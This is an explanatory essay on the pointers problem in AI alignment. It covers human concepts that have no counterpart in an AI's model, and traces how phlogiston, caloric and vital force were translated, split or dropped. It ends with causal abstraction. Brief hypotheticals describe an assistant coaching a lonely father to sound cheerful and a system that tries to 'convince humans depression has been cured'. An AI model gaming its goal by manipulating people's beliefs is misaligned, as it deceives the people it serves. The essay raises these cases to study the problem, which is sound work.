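# Mistaken human concepts and real things missing from an AI's model

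## What does it mean for a human concept to have no counterpart in an AI's model?

People describe what they want in terms of things they believe exist, such as friends, illnesses, forests and souls. This is a problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. A system that learns to predict the world may use quite different concepts, so the term in which someone states a value may match nothing in the system's model. This can happen because the term rests on a false picture of the world, as did phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning matter. It can also happen because the term names something real that the AI doesn't model. What should become of the value depends on whether the person's picture of the world or the AI's model is at fault.

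A woman phones her father every Sunday and wants him not to be lonely. She judges whether he is lonely from his tone, how long he talks, and what she already knows, such as that his neighbour moved away in the spring and that he says less when he is low. Her *world model*, or *ontology*, includes the things, properties and causal relations she uses to describe and predict his life. Loneliness is a *latent variable* in that model, a quantity she infers from observations but never observes directly. A *utility function* assigns each possible state a number representing how much an agent values it. Suppose hers assigns 1 to states in which her father is not lonely and 0 to all others.

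After a cheerful call she might put the probability that he is not lonely at 0.8. Her expected utility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Her actual utility is 1 if he is not lonely and 0 if he is, and she may never find out which. An assistant that coached the old man to sound more cheerful on Sundays would raise her expected utility towards 0.95 without changing how lonely he is.

### The pointers problem

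In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) generalised from cases like this one, claiming that human values are a function of the latent variables in human world models. He models a person as a textbook reasoner whose world model is a network of causes and effects over variables X, and who picks the action that maximises the expected value of a utility u(X). Very little of X is sense data. The reasoner has to infer trees, cars and other people from that data, and even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

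The agent also doesn't need to compute the whole of u. Suppose u is a sum of terms f(Xᵢ), one for each person alive, and a decision affects only the third person. The agent can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore the other terms. So someone can value the happiness of strangers she will never meet or think about, even though nobody could tell this from a record of her choices.

People's values do not seem to take the complete physical state of the world as their input, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. People also seem to want the world itself to be a certain way, and would not be satisfied if only their estimate of it improved. The inputs therefore have to be high-level things that exist in the world. Wentworth illustrates how this can go wrong with a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely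 to think that they are. Wentworth asks, "What, then, should the AI do if there are no ghosts?"

One reply is that the AI should do nothing, since there are no ghosts to please. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) takes that reply seriously and answers it with a more detailed example. A person explains her honesty, her diligence and her not murdering her relatives by the need to keep her ancestors' ghosts happy. Without the ghosts, it is far from obvious what she should go on valuing.

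The pointers problem, as Wentworth states it, is to determine which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means. It gets its name because the agent's latent variables feel to her like pointers to objects rather than parts of a model. A variable's *counterpart* is whatever plays the same role in another world model.

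Wentworth's phrase "functions of variables" allows a concept's counterpart to be made of several parts. Demski's example is depression, which many psychologists regard as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. With five such phenomena, a model can link every pair, which takes ten links, or add a sixth variable and link it to each of the five, which takes only five. A brain with limited capacity has good reason to use the sixth variable, but an AI with capacity to spare might keep the ten links and have no variable for depression. If the sixth variable was only a summary, some function of the other five may well be its counterpart in the AI's model. If the person meant it as a further fact, one that could in principle vary while the five stayed the same, the AI's model contains no such fact. Demski points out that latent variables are ambiguous between these two readings, and people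 seldom say which they intend.

An AI that uses a person's world model to help her inherits her errors, but if it uses a better model, the inputs to her utility function may be undefined. A review printed under Wentworth's post argues that this problem is less serious than it looks because people are learners, and their world model is better seen as a starting point that they expect to refine. That seems right, and it explains how a person can sensibly hold values in terms of a model she knows is imperfect. But as the reviewer grants, someone still has to say how her utility function applies to each possible refinement, including those that contain no ghosts.

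### Two questions and four cases

Wentworth writes that the variables people care about may not match anything in "the AI's world-model and/or the physical world". Whether a concept names something real and whether the AI represents it are separate questions.

| | The AI represents it | The AI does not represent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Something real** | Trees | Gravitational force, for a system that predicts orbits without it |
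| **Nothing real** | Bixonimania, an eye disease that researchers made up | The happiness of ghosts, for an AI whose model has no ghosts |

The upper right cell holds the *omitted variable*, a human variable for something real that the AI's present model does not represent. The lower row holds the *mistaken concept*, a human variable that no accurate model, however rich, can match, because nothing fits all the claims that define it. In the lower left cell, the AI has adopted the mistaken concept.

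Trees are an easy case because they form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Examining one tree tells an observer something about the next, so even an alien with a very different world model would probably notice the pattern. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) turns this into a criterion, under which a concept binds to reality when an agent gets solid predictive power from it and has gone beyond memorising examples. The criterion suits oranges and dogs, but the post lists monogamy and consciousness as concepts that relate much less directly to states of matter. It is harder to tell which of the table's two rows those concepts belong in.

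There is a good experiment on the omitted variable. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, on ten million simulated sequences of planets in orbit. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. When given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also searched for the formula that best described the forces it predicted across a larger set of 10,000 solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, such as the cosine of the cosine of a multiple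 of one mass. For a comparison model given the true masses, velocities and positions, the search returned Newton's law every time.

The researchers generated the orbits from Newton's laws, so force was part of the simulated world and the gap lay in the transformer, even if modern physics leaves room to question whether gravity is really a force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced some of the causes. The original set-up divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the best linear estimate of position from the network's learned codes for those bins had an R² of only about 0.86. A network with such a rough map of space is unlikely to compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues gave their transformer continuous coordinates, added noise to its training contexts, and limited its input to the most recent positions. It then formed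 representations of Newtonian force. Given a longer history, it fitted ellipses instead, as Kepler had.

Another result from Vafa and colleagues suggests why a system that predicts so well could leave out something so central. They had models trained on the board game Othello reconstruct the board. The reconstruction was often wrong, but the set of legal next moves on the reconstructed board was frequently right. Training on next moves rewards a model for distinctions that affect those moves, so a model can lack a real feature of the world and be just as accurate if that feature makes no difference to the task.

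The lower left cell has a recent example. Researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease, bixonimania, and put fake papers about it online. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then passed it on as genuine. The hoax was not subtle, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. What a chatbot writes is only indirect evidence of what its model contains, and nobody has shown that any of these systems uses the disease to predict anything about eyes. Still, the case is a warning against judging whether a concept is sound by looking for it in an AI. Someone who looked for bixonimania would find it, and the agreement between person and machine would look like confirmation.

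In the right-hand column, the same search finds nothing for either gravity or ghosts. Better training could add gravity to the model, as it added force to a transformer. But if ghosts don't exist, no training will add them to an accurate model.

### Three kinds of mistaken concept

Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over what it takes for a concept to fail, because some suspect that the concepts of belief, pain or consciousness may fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* surveys that debate, and its examples fall into three groups.

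Some concepts are *empty*, meaning that they refer to nothing. People once explained bizarre behaviour by appealing to demons, but nothing in present theories of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to be called a demon. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a test that treats the commonplaces about a thing as a description of a role and checks whether anything comes near to playing it. If nothing does, the term refers to nothing. A concept can pass this test even if a good deal of what people believe about the thing is false. Physicists changed their account of light drastically when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, but nobody concluded that light did not exist. Lewis's "near" still leaves room for disagreement about how much error is too much.

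Other concepts are *conflated*, meaning that several things share one role. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that "emotion" covers automatic responses such as fear, higher cognitive emotions such as jealousy, and social constructions, and that very different mechanisms produce these three kinds of state. If he is right, an accurate model has no single variable for emotion. It would still be odd to say that emotions do not exist. The Encyclopedia's entry compares such concepts to "weed", which botany can do without although gardens are full of weeds, and uses the label "conceptual fragmentation" instead. This is the mildest kind of mistake, because each use of the word still refers to something, and the error is to assume that it is always the same sort of thing. Critics of Griffiths doubt that this is a reason to drop a concept, since by the same standard psychology would have to drop the concepts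 of memory and inference.

The third kind of concept is *contradictory*. Nothing could fill its role because its requirements exclude one another, as with "the largest whole number." In 1978, Daniel Dennett argued that the ordinary concept of pain has this problem because it implies both that nobody can be wrong about being in pain and that pain is intrinsically awful. Yet some patients on morphine report excruciating pain that they do not find unpleasant. Either they are wrong about being in pain, or pain need not be awful. Without such reports, someone could hold the concept for a lifetime and never notice the conflict.

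Writers often call all three kinds of concept "incoherent", but strictly the word fits only the third. There might have been ghosts, for example, and we can describe what it would be for them to be happy. People can also disagree about which kind a concept is, as they do with pain. Valerie Hardcastle called pain a "myth" too, but she argued that its neurological basis is so complex that no single thing matches the everyday idea, which makes the concept conflated. Part of her disagreement with Dennett is about which common beliefs about pain belong to its definition.

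### Beliefs about phlogiston

The table treats "the AI represents it" as a yes-or-no matter, which is too simple for an AI that predicts people. To predict accurately what an eighteenth-century chemist will write about a burning candle, a system has to represent his belief that phlogiston is leaving the wax, but it doesn't need to include phlogiston in its own account of the candle.

In the essay *The AI is the model*, an AI's "native ontology" is the world model it uses to predict the world best. A person's *umwelt*, a term from the biologist Jakob Johann von Uexküll, is the world as that person models it. A tick's umwelt is mostly things to climb and warm mammals, which it detects by smell and temperature. To represent someone as wanting to go to the gym, an AI has to model "the gym" as it figures in that person's plans, which leads it to model the rest of her inner world too. An AI that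 predicts people well will therefore have many human concepts, including mistaken ones, within its models of people.

A researcher who finds something ghost-like inside such a system does not yet know which cell of the table applies. Checking what the variable predicts can help. A variable for a chemist's belief in phlogiston predicts what he will write, while a variable for phlogiston itself would have to predict what happens in his flask. Chatbots went wrong with bixonimania by presenting it as a condition that patients have, when it existed only in papers.

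If an AI that acts on people's behalf confused a thing with people's beliefs about it, it could pursue the wrong goal as well as misdescribe the world. Demski imagines a system built to help people get rid of depression that has no variable for depression. It may well have variables for what people believe about depression, and it can influence those beliefs. Demski warns that it might then adopt a new goal, to "convince humans depression has been cured".

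## What became of phlogiston, caloric and vital force?

In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed scientific theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, according to modern science, refer to nothing. His list included the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory of heat and the vital-force theories of physiology. Phlogiston, caloric and vital force were latent variables in the world models of the scientists who believed in them. Laudan concluded that a theory's success is poor evidence that it is true. His critics replied that later scientists had kept much of these theories. How much they kept, and in what form, varies by case.

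### The phlogiston ledger

The German chemists Johann Becher and Georg Stahl developed the theory of phlogiston in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. They held that anything that can burn contains phlogiston and releases it as a flame or an inflammable gas. They thought metals contained it too, and that heating a metal in air drove it out and left a powder, the *calx*, which is an oxide in modern terms. The theory treated burning wood and the change of metal into calx as the same process, as chemists still do. It also explained why a candle goes out in a sealed jar, since the air inside could hold only so much phlogiston, and why heating a calx with charcoal turns it back into metal. Charcoal was thought to be rich in phlogiston, because it burns away almost completely, and to pass some on to the calx.

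Joseph Priestley drew a bolder prediction from the theory in 1783. He believed at the time that "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, was phlogiston itself, so a calx heated in this gas should absorb it and become metal. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, describes how Priestley focused sunlight on lead calx through a large burning lens and got lead, as predicted. Antoine Lavoisier, who held that burning adds oxygen to a substance, argued that the calx had instead given up oxygen, which combined with the inflammable air to make water. Priestley had not noticed this water because he had done the experiment over water. He found it when he repeated the experiment over mercury.

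The theory's best-known difficulty was weight. If burning only removes phlogiston, the phlogiston must weigh as much as the substance loses when it burns. Burning 24.3 g of magnesium (a metal nobody had isolated in Priestley's day) leaves 40.3 g of oxide, so the magnesium's phlogiston must weigh 24.3 − 40.3 = −16 g. Burning 12 g of charcoal leaves almost nothing, so the charcoal's phlogiston must weigh about 12 g. But a chemist who also caught the gas from the charcoal would find 44 g of it, and the phlogiston would then have to weigh 12 − 44 = −32 g.

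| What burns | Weight before | Weight after | Implied weight of phlogiston | Oxygen gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 24.3 g | 40.3 g | −16 g | 16 g |
| Charcoal, weighing only the ash | 12 g | about 0 g | about +12 g | missed, since the gas escapes |
| Charcoal, weighing the gas as well | 12 g | 44 g | −32 g | 32 g |

When everything is weighed, the weight of phlogiston lost is always minus the weight of oxygen gained. Reading "loses phlogiston" as "gains oxygen" therefore makes the weights balance, and it also preserves other parts of the theory. The candle in the jar goes out because the air runs short of oxygen, and charcoal turns a calx into metal by taking its oxygen away. But the reading fails when a metal dissolves in muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid). Phlogistonists said that the metal loses phlogiston in this reaction too, but it gains chlorine and no oxygen.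 The new reading also leaves no substance that a chemist could collect as phlogiston.

Most phlogistonists who took seriously the problem of why metals gain weight when burned accepted that the metal absorbs something from the air, and held that it gives off phlogiston too. Few believed that anything had negative weight. Richard Kirwan thought that the metal absorbed water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), but chemists could extract fixed air from a calx (the residue of a burned metal) only if the calx contained carbon as an impurity, and Kirwan eventually gave up phlogiston theory. The philosopher Philip Kitcher takes Kirwan's defeat as a sign that the theory had no viable defence left by the late 1780s. Chang replies that Kitcher should have looked at Henry Cavendish instead.

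In 1784, Cavendish proposed that oxygen is water deprived of phlogiston and hydrogen is water with phlogiston added, so that exploding the two together makes plain water. If w is an amount of water and p is the phlogiston missing from it, adding oxygen to a metal adds w − p, which is the same as removing phlogiston p and adding water w. If p weighs 1 g, 24.3 g of magnesium gives up 1 g of phlogiston and takes in 17 g of water, and 24.3 − 1 + 17 = 40.3. If p weighs half a gram, the magnesium takes in 16.5 g of water and the total is still 40.3 g. Cavendish saw that the theories with and without phlogiston accounted for the results equally well, and wrote that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest".

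Lavoisier's theory had serious problems of its own. He held that every acid contains oxygen, and he kept expecting chemists to extract it from muriatic acid, which has none. He also held that a fire's heat comes from oxygen gas as it leaves the gaseous state, but gunpowder burns well without air, using oxygen from a solid. Chang names two dozen chemists who resisted the new system, hedged, or raised new objections to it. Many of those who hedged used oxygen to track weights and phlogiston to track what physicists would now call energy.

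In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang argued that chemists should have kept phlogiston for longer. According to Chemistry World's summary of the book, he also argued that they later brought it back, in effect, under different names. This view has some merit. The chemist William Odling had already suggested in 1871 that phlogiston was really potential energy, and electrons are also a good candidate. Chang is persuasive about the 1780s, when a fair count of successes and failures did not clearly favour either side. The benefit of keeping the substance itself is less clear. In Cavendish's version, chemists could not determine how much phlogiston a metal contained by weighing, because any change in the assumed amount could be offset by a change in the assumed amount of water.

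### Which of the phlogistonists' words referred to something?

Priestley discovered a great deal about oxygen, which he called "dephlogisticated air". Phlogiston does not exist, so if the phrase meant "air without phlogiston", it is puzzling how he could have said anything true with it.

Kitcher's solution, proposed in 1978, was to consider each use of a phrase separately. When Priestley reported that his chest felt light after he breathed dephlogisticated air, the phrase referred to the gas he had just inhaled, which was oxygen, and his report was true. When he used the phrase for whatever is left once phlogiston has gone out of the air, it referred to nothing, because nothing fits that description. A term's *reference potential*, as Kitcher called it, is the full range of ways in which a community fixes what the term refers to. On this view "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to something,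 although "phlogiston" never did. The difficulty is that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker had in mind on each occasion, which often requires guessing two centuries later.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz took a more systematic route. In 2009 he proved a *correspondence theorem*, which says when a successful theory must share something with the theory that replaces it. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, sets out its conditions. An old theory T and a new theory T* describe the same observations in shared terms. T contains an unobserved property φ, and in each of at least two different test situations A₁, A₂ and so on, T treats some observable reaction as the sign of it:

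Aᵢ → (φ ↔ Rᵢ)

In words, a sample in situation Aᵢ has φ exactly when it shows reaction Rᵢ. Someone who sees R₁ in the first situation can therefore infer φ and predict R₂ in the second, without having tried it. The new theory has to yield the same predictions by way of its own unobserved properties. Lastly, neither theory may imply anything about which tests an experimenter chooses to run. Given all this, T* must contain a property φ* that accompanies φ throughout the situations A in which the old theory worked:

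A → (φ ↔ φ*)

For metals, A₁ might be heating in air and R₁ crumbling to a calx, while A₂ might be immersion in acid and R₂ forming a salt. The property linking them is being rich in phlogiston. According to Schurz, its counterpart in modern chemistry is being electropositive, or tending to give up electrons. Losing phlogiston corresponds to donating electrons to a bonding partner. This is a better translation than "gains oxygen" because it also covers the metal in acid. It also fits the weights, since the electrons transferred when 24.3 g of magnesium burns weigh about a thousandth of a gram.

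The theorem does not supply a counterpart for phlogiston itself. Schurz explains that the phlogistonists were right about the *outer structure* of being rich in phlogiston, meaning how it relates to what they could observe, but wrong about its *inner structure*, which they took to be the presence of a special substance. A chemist translating "rich in phlogiston" today treats the phrase as a single unit and ignores what its parts seem to mean.

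The theorem assumes exact rules, but the rules of real chemistry have exceptions. Copper, for example, turns to a calx in hot air but releases no inflammable air from muriatic acid. The theorem also fails if a property has only one observable sign. In Aristotle's physics, for example, each kind of motion had a separate cause, so observing one kind could not help predict another. Schurz finds nothing in Newton's physics that corresponds to those causes.

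Even when an old term has a counterpart in the new theory, it may have more than one. Schurz borrows an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, who asked in 1973 what Newton's word "mass" referred to. Relativity has a rest mass m₀, which is the same at any speed, and a relativistic mass m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), which grows with the speed v (c is the speed of light). The two differ by one part in 20,000 at 1% of the speed of light, but at 87% the relativistic mass is about twice the rest mass. Newton never had to choose between them, and nothing he said or did settles which one he meant.

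Philosophers still disagree about to what extent such correspondences mean that the old terms referred to something real. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that phlogiston theory got part of the world's causal structure right and that some of its central terms can count as referring. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, gives "phlogiston" and "gravitational force" as examples of terms that seem to refer to nothing real. If Newton's force is open to this doubt, a long record of accurate prediction is not enough to show that a concept refers to something real.

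### How caloric split in two

Lavoisier removed phlogiston from chemistry but put another invisible substance, *caloric*, at the head of his table of elements. Caloric was supposed to be an elastic fluid whose particles repelled one another and were attracted to ordinary matter. Hot bodies contained more of it, and it flowed from them into colder ones. Adding caloric made a body expand, because the extra particles pushed outwards. Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, also credit the theory with an account of melting. Joseph Black had noticed that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. He inferred that heat can exist in a *latent* form, which a thermometer does not register and which is released when the water freezes.

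Caloric theory led to a better prediction of the speed of sound in air than anyone had managed before. Newton's formula gave about 280 metres per second, some 15% too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for heat to escape, so latent caloric becomes sensible and warms the air. The warmer air pushes back harder, which speeds up the wave. His correction brought the figure close to the measured value of roughly 330 metres per second.

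The most impressive success came from Sadi Carnot, a French engineer who wanted to know the most work a steam engine could do. In 1824 he compared the engine to a water wheel, with caloric falling from a hot boiler to a cold condenser and producing work without being used up. He then imagined an ideal engine that could also run in reverse, using work to lift caloric from cold to hot. Suppose some other engine got more work out of the same fall. It could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the caloric to the boiler, and still have work left over. Repeating this would produce unlimited work without using up any caloric, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can get more work from the same fall than a reversible one, and the most work that a given amount of heat can do depends only on the two temperatures.

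That conclusion is correct, and it is the origin of the second law of thermodynamics. Carnot's argument also relied on a reversible engine. *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (Norton, 2021) calls a reversible process internally contradictory, because its states have to be in perfect, unchanging balance while the process moves from one state to the next. Carnot therefore reached a law that physicists still use by reasoning about an impossible process and about caloric, which does not exist.

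Evidence against caloric had been available since 1798, when Count Rumford described boring cannon in Munich with a blunt drill and boiling about two gallons of water with the heat. The heat seemed inexhaustible as long as the horses kept turning the drill, and Rumford argued that no body can give out a material substance without limit. Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics*, notes that in the standard histories Rumford's work and a similar experiment by Humphry Davy destroyed the basis of the theory. Yet Carnot was still relying on it a quarter of a century later. The case against caloric still lacked a measured rate of exchange between work and heat, which James Joule supplied in the 1840s by letting falling weights turn paddles in a tank of water and recording the rise in temperature. His 1850 figure, 772 foot-pounds of work to warm a pound of water by one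 degree Fahrenheit, is within 1% of the modern value. If work becomes heat at a fixed rate, heat can't be a substance whose total amount never changes.

Rudolf Clausius worked out how to keep Carnot's result without caloric. *A Path from Watt’s Engine to the Principle of Heat Transfer* describes his theory as a synthesis of the conservation of energy with Carnot's principle. For example, suppose a reversible engine draws 1,000 joules of heat from a boiler at 400 kelvin and rejects heat to a condenser at 300 kelvin. The engine turns 250 joules into work and passes on 750, whereas Carnot would have expected all 1,000 to reach the condenser. The heat divided by the temperature is the same at both ends, at 1,000/400 = 2.5 joules per kelvin for the boiler and 750/300 = 2.5 for the condenser. Clausius later named this quantity *entropy*. In Carnot's engine, entropy passes from hot to cold without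 changing in total, as caloric was supposed to.

In other situations, energy plays caloric's role. Mixing a kilogram of water at 80°C with a kilogram at 20°C gives two kilograms at 50°C, as a caloric theorist would have calculated. The hot water loses as much energy as the cold water gains, but the total entropy rises by about 36 joules per kelvin. Caloric therefore has no single successor. The best candidate for what the word referred to is energy when water is mixed and entropy in the steam engine.

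Schurz's own translation, in which the amount of caloric corresponds to the average kinetic energy of molecules, therefore seems too simple. It works for the expansion of a heated gas. But latent heat is potential energy, stored when the bonds in ice break, and in Carnot's argument caloric has to be translated as entropy.

Philosophers have argued about caloric because so much of the theory's success seems to depend on a fluid that doesn't exist. Psillos (1994), in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat*, argues that it did not depend on the fluid. He says that the laws for measuring heat exchange, the treatment of rapid compression and Carnot's theory did not depend on the assumption that heat is a material substance, and that all of them can be derived from thermodynamics. Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, disagrees. He points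 out that caloric theorists used their beliefs about the fluid to get their results. For example, they explained expansion by the repulsion between the fluid's particles.

Chang and Psillos are answering different questions. Chang is right about how caloric theorists reasoned at the time, and Psillos is right that a modern physicist can derive the same laws without the fluid. Schurz and Votsis illustrate the difference. In both the caloric theory and the modern one, more heat produces more outward push, which increases the volume. That pattern survived, but caloric theorists had reached it by thinking about particles that repel one another, and none of them could have said in advance that only the pattern would last.

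### Vital force and being alive

A *vital force* was supposed to explain why living things, unlike dead ones, grow, heal, keep warm and resist decay. In its nineteenth-century forms, the idea had testable consequences. If only living bodies can make the compounds found in them, chemists should fail to make those compounds in the laboratory. If the force is a source of energy, an animal should give out more energy than it gets from its food.

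In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, from ammonium cyanate. This is usually said to have ended belief in a vital force, but the historian Peter Ramberg concluded in 2000 that the story is largely a legend. Wöhler's contemporaries were mainly interested in the discovery that two substances with the same composition could have different properties. A vitalist could also reply that the cyanate itself came from animal matter, as Wöhler acknowledged, and that urea is a waste product that hardly belongs to the living body. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading chemist of the time, went on writing about a vital force. Ramberg argues that later chemists retold the synthesis as the end of vitalism because it gave organic chemistry a founding moment.

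Scientists gave up the testable versions of vital force more slowly. Chemists made one organic compound after another. In 1894, Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter and found that the heat they gave off matched the energy from their food to within about 1%. In 1897, Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast turns sugar into alcohol with no living cells present, although Louis Pasteur had regarded fermentation as an activity of life.

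By then Hans Driesch, the most sophisticated of the vitalists, was at work, and his argument came from an experiment on sea urchins. Wilhelm Roux had earlier killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. It looked as if each cell contained the machinery for its own part of the body. In 1891, Driesch shook apart the two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete larva about half the normal size.

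Driesch argued that something non-mechanical must direct an embryo's development, and he called it *entelechy*, a word he took from Aristotle. Any cell of the early embryo can form any part of the animal, depending on its position in the whole. If a machine were responsible, he reasoned, every fragment of the embryo would have to contain the entire machine, but no machine with different parts in different places stays whole when someone cuts it up. He argued in the same way from heredity, since one cell in an ovary gives rise to many eggs and each egg can produce a whole animal. His third argument came from human action. People respond in the same way to the same news in English and in German, though the sounds are quite different, while changing a single word can alter their response completely. Driesch thought that no mechanism could react like that to the meaning of a sentence.

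The weak step in Driesch's argument is the claim about machines. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann worked out that a machine can carry a complete description of itself and copy it into each of its parts. Biologists soon found that cells do something similar. Each cell of the early sea urchin has a full set of DNA, and signals from neighbouring cells affect which parts of it the cell uses. Driesch was right that every part contains the whole plan, but he had not thought of a plan that could be stored as text.

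The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recalled raising a more serious objection to entelechy, that Driesch had given no laws for it, so it predicted nothing beyond what biologists had already seen. They could credit entelechy when a larva regrew and say it had not acted when a larva failed to, but they could not use it to predict which would happen. Schurz's theorem does not apply to such a concept. Chemists, by contrast, could use "rich in phlogiston" to predict from a metal's behavior in fire how it would behave in acid. Because entelechy allowed no such prediction, biologists would not know what to look for if they searched modern biology for the one property that corresponds to it.

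The word "alive", by contrast, stayed in use after biologists stopped believing in a vital force. Doctors and farmers had always judged whether something was alive by whether it breathed, grew or moved, and they could go on doing so. The change mostly affected borderline cases, such as viruses and frozen embryos. A vital force would be either present or absent in each of these, but if life is a cluster of activities, they may have some of them and not others, and there need be no further fact about whether they are alive. Some philosophers expect consciousness to follow the same course, although the comparison is disputed.

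### When do people say that a thing does not exist?

Scientists could have kept the word "phlogiston" for electron transfer, as they kept "light" for electromagnetic radiation. Whether to say "it does not exist" or "it is not what people thought" depends partly on how a word gets its reference. On a *descriptivist* theory, the kind behind David Lewis's test, a word refers to whatever comes near enough to fitting the description people attach to it. On a *causal-historical* theory, it refers to whatever people were in contact with when the word came into use, even if they described it badly. Mallon, Machery and colleagues point out that philosophers who argue that beliefs do not exist because everyday psychology is false need a descriptivist theory for their argument to work.

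Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, tested how ordinary speakers handle such cases. They told participants about the catoblepas, which medieval scholars described as a kind of bull with scales on its back, a head so heavy that it always hung down, and eyes that instantly killed anyone who looked into them. No animal fits this description, but the accounts went back to encounters with wildebeest. One group tended to disagree with the statement that catoblepas exist. Another group, who read much the same story, tended to agree that catoblepas are wildebeest.

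The two answers look inconsistent, since wildebeest exist. Nichols and colleagues conclude that terms for natural kinds are ambiguous between a descriptivist reading, on which nothing is a catoblepas, and a causal-historical one, on which a catoblepas is a misdescribed wildebeest. The conversation determines which reading people adopt. The same shift occurs in chemistry, where people naturally say both that phlogiston does not exist and that Priestley's dephlogisticated air was oxygen.

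People's verdicts on such sentences may not reveal what their words refer to. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) rejects the usual method of asking participants for their intuitions about reference and recommends getting them to use the term themselves. Its experiments still found that both descriptive and causal-historical elements helped fix the reference of a biological term. It concludes that no one theory fits every natural kind term, and that some terms are descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some a hybrid. If so, asking a person whether ghosts or phlogiston "really exist" is a poor way to find out what she would count as a counterpart, because her answer may change with the wording of the question even when her beliefs about the world do not.

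### Translation, split and disappearance

An old concept can have a *partial translation*, as "rich in phlogiston" does. One property in the new model then explains the concept's successful predictions, without the false claim about what the property consists of. A concept can also *split*, as caloric and Newtonian mass did, when two quantities in the new model replace one in the old. Or the posited cause can *disappear while the phenomenon remains*, as happened with entelechy, the supposed cause of life. These outcomes apply to particular expressions, so one theory can contain several of them. For example, the model that replaced phlogiston theory has no such substance, but it still includes burning, and phrases containing the word "phlogiston" can be translated into it.

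These cases also show that the kind of mistake a concept contains can depend on how we define it. If caloric means an elastic fluid, the concept is empty, because there is no such fluid. If it means whatever passes from hot bodies to cold ones while its total stays constant, the concept is conflated, because energy fits that description in some cases and entropy in others. A physicist in 1820 had no reason to distinguish these meanings and would probably have said that he meant both. The physics does not determine what should then become of a value that someone has placed on heat.

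## How does causal modelling separate the two cases?

To say when a concept such as caloric has a counterpart, we need a precise account of how one world model can match another. Over the past decade, computer scientists and philosophers have developed such an account, called *causal abstraction*. It compares models by what they predict will happen when someone intervenes to change something.

The models it compares are *structural causal models*. Each has a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. In a model of a lamp, the equation might be "lamp = switch", meaning that the lamp is on exactly when the switch is. An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Turning on the switch therefore lights the lamp, but lighting the lamp with a battery does not move the switch.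 A model's *context* is the set of background conditions it takes as given, such as whether the house has power.

### Two routes to the same answer

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 people voting on a proposition. The campaign in favour can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each advertisement, each vote and the total number of votes in favour. The voters fall into three groups of 33, such as young singles or older, wealthy voters, and an advertisement has the same influence on everyone in a group. The coarse model keeps the advertisement variables but replaces the others with the number of votes in favour from each group and the winning side.

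An *abstraction map* turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one. Here it adds up the votes in each group and checks for a majority. Suppose the campaign runs one advertisement and we want to predict the result in coarse terms. We can run the advertisement in the detailed model, read off all 99 votes, and then apply the map, which might give 20, 12 and 25 votes and a win with 57. Or we can run the advertisement in the coarse model and let its equations produce the group totals directly. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if these two routes always end in the same place. In symbols:

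τ(L(u, i)) = H(u′, i′)

L(u, i) is the state that the detailed model L reaches in context u after intervention i, and τ is the abstraction map. H is the coarse model, and u′ and i′ are the coarse versions of the context and the intervention. The equation must hold in every context and for every intervention the modeller allows.

Some interventions have no coarse version. Making all 33 people in a group vote yes sets that group's total to 33. Making voter 3 vote yes, without intervening on anyone else, leaves the total anywhere between 1 and 33, so it neither sets the total nor leaves it alone. Beckers and Halpern derive the translation of interventions from the map, and leave it undefined where the map doesn't determine one.

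Rubenstein and colleagues proposed an earlier definition in 2017 that was too permissive because it let the modeller choose this translation separately. Suppose a lamp follows its switch in one model, but the two are unconnected in another. If the only intervention allowed in the unconnected model is to set both lamp and switch by hand to the same value, a modeller can pair that intervention with flipping the switch in the connected model. Each model then counts as an abstraction of the other, although the switch controls the lamp in only one of them.

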